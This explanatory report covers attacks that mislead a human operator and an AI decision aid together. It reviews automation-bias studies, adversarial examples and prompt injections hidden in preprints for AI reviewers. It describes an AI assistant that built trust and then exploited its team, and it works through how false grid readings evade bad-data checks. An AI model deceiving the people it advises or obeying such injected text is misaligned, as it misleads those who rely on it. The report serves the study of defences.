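# Manipulating a human operator and an AI decision aid together: the concept and the evidence

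## What it means to manipulate a person and their AI adviser together

Many people now make decisions after seeing a computer's recommendation. For instance, a radiologist looking for lung cancer may read a CT scan alongside software that marks suspicious nodules. The radiologist makes the final decision, and the software ought to provide a second chance of a correct reading, but both rely on the same file. If someone breaks into the hospital network and adds a fake tumour to the scan before anyone opens it, the software may flag the tumour and the radiologist may see it too, so each will seem to confirm the other.

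Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, built software that alters CT scans, and the altered scans misled three radiologists and a prize-winning screening model nearly every time. The researchers tested the radiologists and the model separately, and the radiologists never saw the model's output. The study therefore shows that one forgery can mislead both a person and a machine, but it leaves open the harder question of what happens when the person can also see the machine's answer.

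A person in the radiologist's position is the operator: whoever makes or approves the final decision. The software is a decision aid, a term that covers any automated system supplying a recommendation, alert, summary or proposed action. Together they form a human-AI pair. Dual-target manipulation is a deliberate attempt to change both what the aid outputs and what the operator decides, so that the pair fails. The phrase is a description and not an established term, and security researchers have barely touched the subject under any name. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, went through 9,275 papers from 2021 to 2025 on attacks against machine-learning models and found nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. (Their list holds only that kind of paper, so decades of psychology on pilots and autopilots fall outside it.)

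### The decision cycle

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) divides the work of an operator and an AI aid into four steps. An input arrives, the aid recommends an action that may be wrong, and the operator either accepts the recommendation or does something else. The operator then sees a good or bad result and learns a little about when to believe the aid.

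In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, online workers sorted objects as defective or sound with an aid that was right 80% of the time. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and working the answer out independently earned nothing. Always accepting and never accepting both averaged zero, so workers could make money only by learning where the aid failed (on blue squares, for example). Halfway through, the researchers swapped in a version that was right 85% of the time. When the new version failed on objects that workers had learned to trust the aid with, pairs of worker and aid did worse than pairs that got no update.

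No attacker was involved, but the result suggests that one could gain by moving the aid's errors into cases the operator has stopped checking, even if the aid's overall accuracy stays high. It also shows why trust, which is what the operator reports feeling about the aid, should be distinguished from reliance, which is how often the operator follows it, since only reliance changes decisions.

### Four forms

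In *shared-input deception*, one false or altered input misleads the operator and the aid separately. The tumour added to the CT scan is an example.

In *relayed deception*, the attacker misleads the aid, and the aid's output then misleads the operator. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered a picture so slightly that it still looked ordinary, and a commercial AI model then answered that a drug known to cause birth defects was generally safe in pregnancy. People have also tried relayed deception outside the laboratory, in peer review, where the aid is an AI reviewer and the operator is an editor who relies on its assessment. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found 18 scientific preprints with concealed instructions, often in white or microscopic text, for any AI reviewer to give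 a favourable assessment.

In *two-channel deception*, an attacker manipulates the operator and the aid separately, in ways that support each other. For example, a fraudster edits an invoice so that payment software passes it, then phones the clerk posing as the supplier. Zhang and colleagues altered an image of a headline announcing that a famous billionaire had died. People still saw the headline, but the AI model Grok processed the image as a photograph of Elon Musk and named him when someone asked who it was. The headline didn't name the billionaire and Grok didn't say that anyone had died, but a reader who combines the two would wrongly conclude that Musk had died. Zhang and colleagues class this with their other attacks, but it seems to be two-channel deception, since the headline influences the reader and the alteration influences the model.

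An *attack on reliance* tries to make the operator follow the aid too much or too little, or to exhaust the operator's attention. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), an AI assistant did not attack its team for the first ten rounds, then spent the next fifteen exploiting the trust it had built. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes a subtler version, in which the attacker rewrites only the explanation attached to a wrong answer and does not change the input, the model or the displayed answer.

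Only shared-input and two-channel deception are strictly dual-target, because only in these does the attacker's material act directly on both parties. Relayed deception attacks the aid to influence the operator. Most attacks on reliance also act on one party, changing how the operator treats the aid without needing the aid to make any new error. An exception is Dual Denial of Decision, a proposed attack that would use up the aid's computing resources and the operator's attention together. A Google DeepMind taxonomy of traps for AI agents, summarised in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, lists the human supervisor as one of six targets. One of its authors calls the attack surface combinatorial, and two-channel deception is one of those combinations.

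The distinction affects which defences work. A second radiologist who has not seen the software's output is a good defence against relayed deception but nearly useless against a forged scan.

### How a small change misleads a model

Relayed deception often depends on a gap between what a person sees in an input and what a model computes from it. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why such inputs exist by starting from the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Nudge every number by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, and the total shifts by

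ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is how many numbers there are. No single pixel changes visibly, but n is enormous. Take a small colour image of 150,000 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, an average weight of 0.01, and a nudge of 0.004, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The total moves by 6. In a standard logistic model, which converts the total into a probability, that is enough to turn a 5% chance of "tumour" into about 95%.

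Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, and showed that an attacker can calculate which way to change every pixel in a single step, with little computation. An image altered to mislead one model often misleads others too. Twelve years later, Zhang and colleagues used decade-old methods to build such images against publicly available models, and tested them on six commercial systems, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In hundreds of attempts to disguise a person's identity or get past content filters, success rates ran from 22% to 100%.

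An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that defining adversarial examples as changes people cannot see, or would not fall for, would make human victims impossible by definition. If the definition depends only on the attacker's aim, experiments can test whether an input fools a machine, a person or both.

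### Accidents and honest arguments

Aids also make mistakes without an attacker, and these can look identical to the operator, but an attack is intentional. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an integrity violation as "deliberate interference" that makes a system produce the predictions an adversary wants. Accidental errors cluster where the model is weak, and an operator can learn where that is, as the workers sorting blue squares did. Because an attacker chooses which case to target, an aid's accuracy on ordinary inputs is poor evidence of how well the operator and aid will perform under attack.

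Manipulation also differs from persuasion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define rational persuasion as influence through relevant facts and sound reasons, which succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and deception is the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs. An aid that uses accurate evidence to talk an operator out of a diagnosis is therefore persuading the operator, and nobody has attacked the pair. Outcomes alone do not always distinguish persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because either could have changed a belief. Their definition of manipulation applies only to the operator, because the aid has no deliberation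 to respect or bypass in that sense. For the aid, NIST's criterion of deliberate interference is enough.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

A joint failure is a case in which both the aid and the final human decision are wrong. Suppose an attack makes the aid wrong in 60% of cases and would make an operator working alone wrong in 20%. The first figure is plausible, since altered mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* misled a diagnostic model in 69.1% of the cases it had previously got right. If the two sets of errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, of cases.

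Independence is a generous assumption, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Write p and q for the two error rates and ρ for the correlation between the errors. Then

P(both wrong) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

With ρ at 0.3, this comes to 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.196, or about 18%.

At the error rates above, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to a κ of about 0.21, which falls between published results for human-machine and human-human pairs. In those studies, κ measures how far two parties fail on the same pictures, with 0 for chance overlap and 1 for perfect agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, found that the overlap between people and image-recognition networks was little above chance. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average κ of 0.49 between pairs of human observers, with individual pairs ranging from 0.15 to 0.81. Nobody had chosen the pictures in these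 studies to mislead both parties, but a forger can. When radiologists and a model assessed the authentic and tampered scans of Mirsky and colleagues without communicating, their κ was 0.84, though here it measured agreement on the diagnosis.

If operators can now see the aid's answer, and they err in 60% of the cases where the aid is wrong, the joint failure rate is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, because the aid is wrong in 60% of cases. Correlation between their errors cannot explain this figure, since operators who would be wrong in 20% of cases on their own could be wrong alongside the aid in at most 20%. The aid must therefore have caused operator errors that account for at least 16 of the 36 percentage points. The obvious candidate explanation is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available information.

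An operator and an AI aid can make errors together because they share an altered input or because the aid misleads the operator. Counting joint failures does not distinguish these causes, but retesting operators on the same inputs with the aid's output hidden does. If they still misread the inputs, the inputs caused the errors, and if they recover, the aid did. Few studies make this comparison. In their 2025 paper, Fan and colleagues criticize earlier work for mostly testing people and models in isolation. Their simulation links the two through trust that rises and falls with the aid's record, but it assumes that attacks cannot deceive the operator directly and draws the two parties' errors independently. It can therefore represent deception relayed through the aid and attacks on the operator's reliance, but not a forged scan that deceives both directly.

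### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test needs four conditions, with the operator seeing the aid's output in all of them. The share of wrong final decisions might come out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Operator not attacked | Operator attacked |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid not attacked** | 10% | 20% |
| **Aid attacked** | 30% | 60% |

Attacking the aid alone adds 20 points and attacking the operator alone adds 10. If the effects were additive, attacking both would give 40%. It gives 60%, and the extra 20 points are the interaction. An interaction is plausible because an alert operator can catch the aid's errors and a correct aid can warn a misled operator, but the double attack removes both checks.

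To study shared-input deception, an experimenter has to give the altered scan to the software and the clean one to the radiologist, and then do the reverse. A real attacker would have no reason to split the input this way, but without these two conditions the experimenter has nothing to compare the double attack with.

This is the factorial design that medical researchers use to test two treatments at once, and it has two known difficulties. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the interaction as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀ (both, first only, second only, neither), but stress one of these difficulties, which is that the result depends on the scale. In ratios, attacking the aid triples the 10% error rate and attacking the operator doubles it, so the 60% rate under both attacks is the product of the two effects and there is no interaction. For a hospital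 counting harmed patients, added errors per hundred decisions seem the right unit, but researchers should commit to a scale before they see the data.

The other difficulty is that factorial trials are frequently too small to detect interactions, as Walter and Belo note. At the invented rates, detecting the 20-point interaction with the usual 80% power takes about 140 independent decisions per condition, while detecting the equally large effect of attacking the aid alone takes about 60. Repeated decisions by the same few radiologists would not count as independent.

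The following sections compare each study with this design. The CT experiment filled none of the design's four cells because no radiologist in it saw the software's answer.

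## Why people follow wrong automated advice: experiments from 1998 to 2026

By the 1990s many airliners carried computers that monitored the engines, followed the route and gave the crew instructions for handling faults. Psychologists working with NASA wanted to know what pilots would do when the computer was wrong. They were concerned with accidents, but their experiments are also early evidence on one of the four conditions set out above, the one in which the aid is wrong and nobody has misled the operator directly.

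The researchers distinguished *commission errors*, in which the operator follows wrong automated advice, from *omission errors*, in which the operator misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

### Pilots and students in simulators

In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), 25 airline pilots flew a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed. They missed about 55% of the failures that triggered no alert. The display also showed a false engine-fire alert that the other instruments did not support, and every pilot who received it shut the engine down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would not shut down an engine because of such a message alone, and would only reduce its power to idle. Pilots also tended to remember confirming signs that had never appeared, so operators' later accounts of why they believed an aid are unreliable.

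Mosier and colleagues also held the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found that pattern only after the fact, and it may reflect that conscientious pilots check more and make fewer errors.

The study had no group flying without the automation, so pilots might have missed some of the silent failures even without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick addressed this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students at a simplified flight display used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching four gauges and a map. They pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and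 told them which button to press. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

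The aid still helped overall. Skitka's averages allow a full account of where it gained and lost (the unaided score on the last kind of event follows by subtraction):

| | Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aid gave a correct prompt** | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| **Aid stayed silent** | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| **Aid gave a wrong instruction** | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
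| **All events** | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

At these rates, the aid would have kept its advantage until it failed on about one in five events, if the students had kept relying on it as before and all mistakes were equally serious. Mistakes in a cockpit are not equally serious, because shutting down a healthy engine is much worse than pressing a button late.

In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference, which suggests that a second person watching the same screen is not an independent check. Telling students that they must verify the aid's directives also made no difference, nor did printing "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omissions.

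Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a similar pattern for omissions among professionals, rather than students, in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*. When a device that usually warned experienced controllers of converging aircraft failed, fewer of them noticed the conflict than when they had worked without the device.

### An explanation based on attention

Psychologists also called part of this behaviour *complacency*, which meant detecting fewer malfunctions in an automated system than one would when doing the same job by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap heavily and that both come from how operators divide their attention.

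In their account, an operator has several jobs and cannot watch everything. Checking a reliable aid rarely turns up anything, so the operator gradually focuses on the jobs that still need a person. Usually nothing bad happens, which strengthens the habit, and some researchers call this learned carelessness. When the aid fails, the operator is looking elsewhere, or is looking at the right instrument without taking in what it shows.

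An omission error fits this account easily. An operator who makes a commission error, however, may never have looked at the other instruments, may have looked without much attention, or may have seen that they contradicted the aid and discounted them. Making the instruments easier to find would help only an operator who wasn't looking. A record of where people looked can identify those operators, but it can't distinguish someone who failed to take in a contradiction from someone who noticed it and sided with the aid.

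The account has good support for tasks like Skitka's, where a demanding manual job competes with monitoring. Complacency is most common under that kind of load. It affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone does not remove it. A radiologist reading one mammogram at a time has fewer competing jobs, so it wasn't obvious that complacency would also occur in a clinic.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

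Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they described as an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly was as follows:

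| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made readers much more accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those cases wrong. When the suggestion was correct, experience made almost no difference. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated how suspicious the mammogram was.

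These numbers do not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the gap between each reader's two scores must reflect help from correct suggestions. The two scores also come from different mammograms, which may have differed in difficulty.

An experiment with ten readers from the British breast-screening programme compared their performance with and without an AI tool. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, recorded the readers' eye movements as they read mammograms alone and later with a commercial AI tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers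 that the tool missed. The readers made more omission errors on those cancers when they used the tool, and their median sensitivity, which is the share of cancers a reader catches, fell from 71% to 39%.

Eye movements changed much less than detections did. On the cancers the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the tool and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was about 4% shorter with the tool. A 6% drop in the fixation rate seems unlikely to explain by itself the loss of nearly half the detections. Perhaps the few lost fixations were the important ones, or perhaps readers looked at the tumour and decided that an unmarked spot was probably not cancer.

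In cases where the tool wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it, the opposite of what automation bias would predict. This may be because every reader did the unaided round first. If readers had become less willing to call patients back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and cleared more healthy patients. That could also explain some of the drop in sensitivity, and randomising the order would show how much.

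In another recent study, from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians with a systematically biased diagnostic model. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell from 73% without the model to 61.7% with it. That loss is substantial but much smaller than the one in Dratsch's experiment. The direction of the effect is well established, but its size depends heavily on the task and on the comparison the researchers use.

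### Physicians and language models

A language model gives a physician a written diagnosis with reasons, which takes more work to check than a mark on an image. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

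Physicians given unchanged recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the altered set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other cases were unaffected, the average loss was about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If those who ignored it lost nothing, the loss among the rest would be about 40 points per flawed case.

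But here too the comparison group had good advice, so the gap between the groups reflects both the harm of wrong recommendations and the loss of right ones. The trial also doesn't show that training is useless, because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, every physician had taken the course and there was no untrained group for comparison.

A second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, June 2026), gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95%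 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

So at least some of the physicians could reason better about these cases when a cue showed them where to be careful. Part of their difficulty seems to have been knowing which recommendations to doubt. The researchers tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the effect of each alone is unknown. The traffic light is also automated advice, and it could be wrong.

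### What makes people defer

*Saving effort* is the most natural explanation, and the evidence for it is mostly correlational. Skitka's students made more errors if they said that the aid had let them offload responsibility, with a correlation of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. But they answered the questionnaire after the task, and someone who had just followed the aid all session might well describe it that way. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as advice gets harder to verify, but this could be because they are saving effort or because they try to check and fail. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to vary the effort of checking while keeping its difficulty the same.

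*Reduced checking after a run of correct advice* has the best experimental support of the five mechanisms. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced 'Complacency'*, 1993) compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability changed during the session. People caught far fewer failures when reliability was constant. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (*Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, 2008) let some trainees experience a decision aid failing and only warned the others that it might. The trainees who had seen failures checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards. Dratsch and colleagues gave every group correct advice on the first ten mammograms, so their study can't show how much those ten contributed.

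*Time pressure* can mean having several jobs at once or having too little time for one. Laboratory work supports an effect of competing jobs. In the clinical studies, the idea that a shortage of time contributes is a guess. An editorial on Jabbour's study predicted that the usual pressures on clinicians would compound errors of this kind, but the study had not tested that. The physicians in the 2025 trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with wrong advice, so a rush isn't necessary for the effect.

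*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one considers. If the aid's answer comes first, anchoring would make the operator more likely to repeat the aid's mistakes. The clinical trials above fit this idea but don't test it, because none varied whether the physician or the aid answered first. A common proposal for protecting the pair is to make the operator decide before seeing advice, but anchoring on one's own answer can also cause mistakes. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which teams of experienced players answered, saw suggestions from two AI teammates, then gave a final answer. When the team's first answer was wrong and one AI agreed with it, teams failed to take up an available correct suggestion 64.5% of the time.

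*Low confidence in one's own judgement* would explain why junior radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often. But experience can't be randomly assigned, and it brings knowledge as well as confidence. A radiologist who can see that a suggestion is wrong needs less confidence to reject it than one who is unsure. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025) found that a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less-experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and that biased output greatly reduced the improvement. The people who defer most may therefore be those who gain most from it. Studies that ask people how confident they are find that confident people rely less on aids, but that is still a correlation.

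None of these mechanisms depends on the advice coming from a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. At least part of automation bias may be an ordinary response to advice from a source that seems competent.

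### People also reject good advice

People readily abandon algorithms they have seen make mistakes, so they do not simply believe machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person.

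Gor and colleagues saw something similar during a tournament, when an AI teammate interrupted a question about a man in a multicoloured top hat to answer "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI for the rest of the game. But people can be right to act on an aid's errors. In these tournaments, eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on, and most mutings came later than would have been ideal.

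Gor and colleagues found that when the players could read an AI's suggestion before deciding, they rejected correct suggestions more often (3.9% of opportunities) than they gave up right answers for wrong ones (1.7%). The players were experts, had already committed to an answer, and knew that the AI agents varied widely in quality. All of this probably made them harder to mislead than a junior radiologist looking at a finished suggestion.

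Physicians may also leave good advice unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little from the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or asked poor questions and never seen its best answers.

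The same person can follow an aid too readily and later refuse to use it after seeing it fail. An attacker could benefit from either, so over-reliance and under-reliance do not cancel out.

### When following wrong advice is reasonable

A doctor who follows an aid that is right 95% of the time may misdiagnose a patient when the aid is wrong, without having acted irrationally. Almost any sensible policy for using an imperfect aid leads to some wrong decisions, and an experiment that looks only at the aid's errors will find only those wrong decisions.

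A small calculation shows how misleading this can be. Take a yes-or-no decision and an aid that is right in 90% of cases. Operator A follows 98% of its correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Operator B is more sceptical, following 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. In an experiment made up of wrong advice, A looks three times as biased as B. Over all cases, though, A is right in

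0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 92.2%

and B in

0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 80%.

Operator A beats the aid alone as well, despite falling for most of its mistakes.

Checking also has a cost. If r is the chance that the advice is right, d the chance that a check would catch an error, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and c the cost of the check, then checking pays when

(1 − r) × d × L > c

If advice is right 94% of the time, a check catches 90% of errors, and following wrong advice loses 10 points, checking saves an average of 0.54 points (0.06 × 0.90 × 10). An operator who would lose more than about half a point on other work by checking should follow the advice without checking it.

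This defence fits some participants better than others. In Dratsch's experiment, a radiologist with no prior view of the system who saw ten correct suggestions in a row could reasonably estimate its accuracy at about 92%. That estimate follows the standard rule of adding one success and one failure to the record. Over the next 40 mammograms, the system's accuracy was 70%. Radiologists who deferred too much may have drawn a fair conclusion from an unrepresentative sample.

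Mosier's pilots are harder to excuse, because the loss from shutting down a healthy engine is large, the other instruments were in front of them, and by their own account the message did not justify what they did. Skitka's students fall somewhere in between. They were taking part for course credit, so they had little to lose. But they knew that the gauges were always right, so a student who noticed a contradiction had no good reason to side with the aid. If the students had been saving attention deliberately, we might also expect them to have spent it on the joystick task, but they tracked the target no better than students without the aid.

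To tell bias from reasonable reliance, a study needs the comparison described earlier, with the aid's output hidden. It also has to include correct advice in realistic proportions and establish what the operators knew about the aid's accuracy. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy could come from losing the aid's help, or from the errors that a sound policy of relying on the aid sometimes produces. The study should also record whether operators looked at the contradicting evidence and how much time and effort that took, because the case for bias is strongest when operators followed the advice despite having reliable evidence against it that was easy to check.

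Skitka's first experiment comes closest to this standard, though the stakes were low. Taib and colleagues recorded unaided reading and eye movements, but their test set contained far more AI errors than would occur in a screening clinic. The 2025 physician trial included correct advice but had no group working without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that compared both correct and incorrect advice with a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, and incorrect support pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Incorrect support therefore did harm, but whether relying on the aid is a bad policy depends on how often the aid is wrong.

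### Errors that nobody chose to exploit

The experimenters planted most of these errors to imitate accidents, and made them frequent because an experiment with one error in a thousand cases would need an enormous number of participants. Twelve of Skitka's 100 events involved a failure of the aid, as did 12 of the 40 test mammograms in Dratsch's study and three of the six cases in each physician trial. An attacker may need only one wrong decision, and could wait for a long run of correct advice before causing it. The work on learned carelessness suggests that operators would then check less than the participants in these experiments did. However, frequent errors can also inflate the harm that a study reports.

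Skitka spread the failures evenly over the different kinds of event, but an attacker can choose the case in which the aid fails. The break-even point of one failure in five therefore offers no protection, because it applies only if the average failure does the same harm as in the experiment.

The experimenters also did not alter the operator's other evidence. The gauges were correct, the mammograms were genuine and the written cases contained the facts needed for a diagnosis, so a participant who ignored the aid and looked carefully had a fair chance of being right. These studies therefore provide a good deal of evidence about relayed deception, in which the only false information comes through the aid. They did not test what a pilot would do if someone had falsified the engine temperature to agree with the fire alert.

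## False readings sent to control rooms, 2009 to 2013

In Skitka's experiments, a student who doubted the aid could check gauges that were always right. Control room operators often have no such independent check, because their screens and the automated alarms take data from the same instruments. An attacker who falsifies the readings can mislead the operator and the alarms at once. This is shared-input deception. Engineers had worked out how to do it, and someone had written the code for a real plant, long before AI models began advising people.

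### How a control room knows the state of a power grid

Nobody can observe the condition of a whole power grid directly. Meters measure the power flowing along the lines and through the junctions, called buses, and send their readings to a control centre. A program there, called a state estimator, uses the readings to estimate the condition of the network, chiefly the voltage angle at each bus. The staff use this estimate to consider what might fail next and how they would respond, such as by raising a generator's output. In this report's terms, the estimator is the decision aid and the staff are the operator.

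A grid has more meters than unknown quantities, so the readings overlap, which helps to expose faulty meters. The program finds the state that best fits all the readings, calculates what each meter should show in that state, and subtracts this from the actual reading. The differences are called residuals. If their combined size exceeds a threshold, the program reports bad data.

### How false readings pass the check

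Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can change the estimate without changing the residuals at all. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) set out the full argument in a journal article with the same title. They used a simplified linear model of a grid, in which

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknown quantities, and e is the meters' random error. H is a matrix that converts any state of the grid into the readings it should produce. The grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines determine H.

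Suppose there is one unknown, x, and two equally accurate meters, with H = (1, 2). The first meter should then read x and the second should read 2x. If the true value is 10 and the meters have no random error, three cases look like this:

| | Readings | Estimate of x | Readings expected at that estimate | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | (10, 20) | 10 | (10, 20) | 0 |
| **First reading altered** | (15, 20) | 11 | (11, 22) | 4.5 |
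| **Both readings altered** | (15, 30) | 15 | (15, 30) | 0 |

Altering one meter shifts the estimate by only 1 and leaves an obvious inconsistency, while adding 5 to the first reading and 10 to the second shifts it by 5 and leaves none. Random error does not expose the two-meter change. If the genuine readings were (10.2, 19.9), the residual would be about 0.22 both before and after the attack.

The general proof is short. The estimator multiplies the readings by a matrix K = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW, where W gives more weight to more accurate meters, so the estimate is x̂ = Kz. Multiplying K by H gives the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. Now let the attacker choose any error c and add a = Hc to the readings. The new estimate is

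K(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. The check measures whether the readings agree with one another, and these do, because they are what a real grid in a different state would have produced. The attacker does not even need to know the true state.

A variation exploits the check's tolerance for random error. If the threshold in the example above were 0.5, someone who controlled only the second meter could raise its reading from 20 to 21.1 and shift the estimate to about 10.4 without triggering an alarm.

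### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker has to know H, and utilities normally keep the current version inside their control centres. H also changes often, as equipment fails or crews take it out for maintenance. The attacker must also be able to alter the reading from every meter whose entry in Hc is not zero, either at the meter or between the meter and the estimator. Many meters are in guarded substations.

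The number of meters can be small, though. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the largest with 300 buses and 1,122 meters. If the attacker did not need to cause a specific error, four meters were enough in every grid. Most buses connect to only a few others, so a false value at one bus affects only the meters around it. An attacker limited to a random selection of meters would do much worse. In the largest grid, controlling a random 30% of the meters gave about a 60% chance that an undetectable attack was possible.

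An attacker typically had to tamper with about 10 meters to put a chosen error into one quantity without changing any others. This version of the attack is the most relevant to control room staff, because the attacker could leave alone any quantity the staff can verify another way.

If the staff see only the estimate, the error reaches them through the estimator. If someone becomes suspicious and calls up the raw readings, those are also false and agree with the estimate, so the obvious way to check the aid would seem to confirm that it was right.

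The simulations included no human operators. Liu and colleagues suggest that experienced staff might notice something odd, but they did not test this. The suggestion is plausible, because a dispatcher who knows how much power a city usually draws at 3 a.m. has information that did not come from that night's meters. Liu and colleagues' linear model also becomes less accurate for large grids, where they expect the attack may have less effect, although they cite 2010 work on a related attack designed for the more realistic nonlinear model.

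### Protected meters and independent measurements

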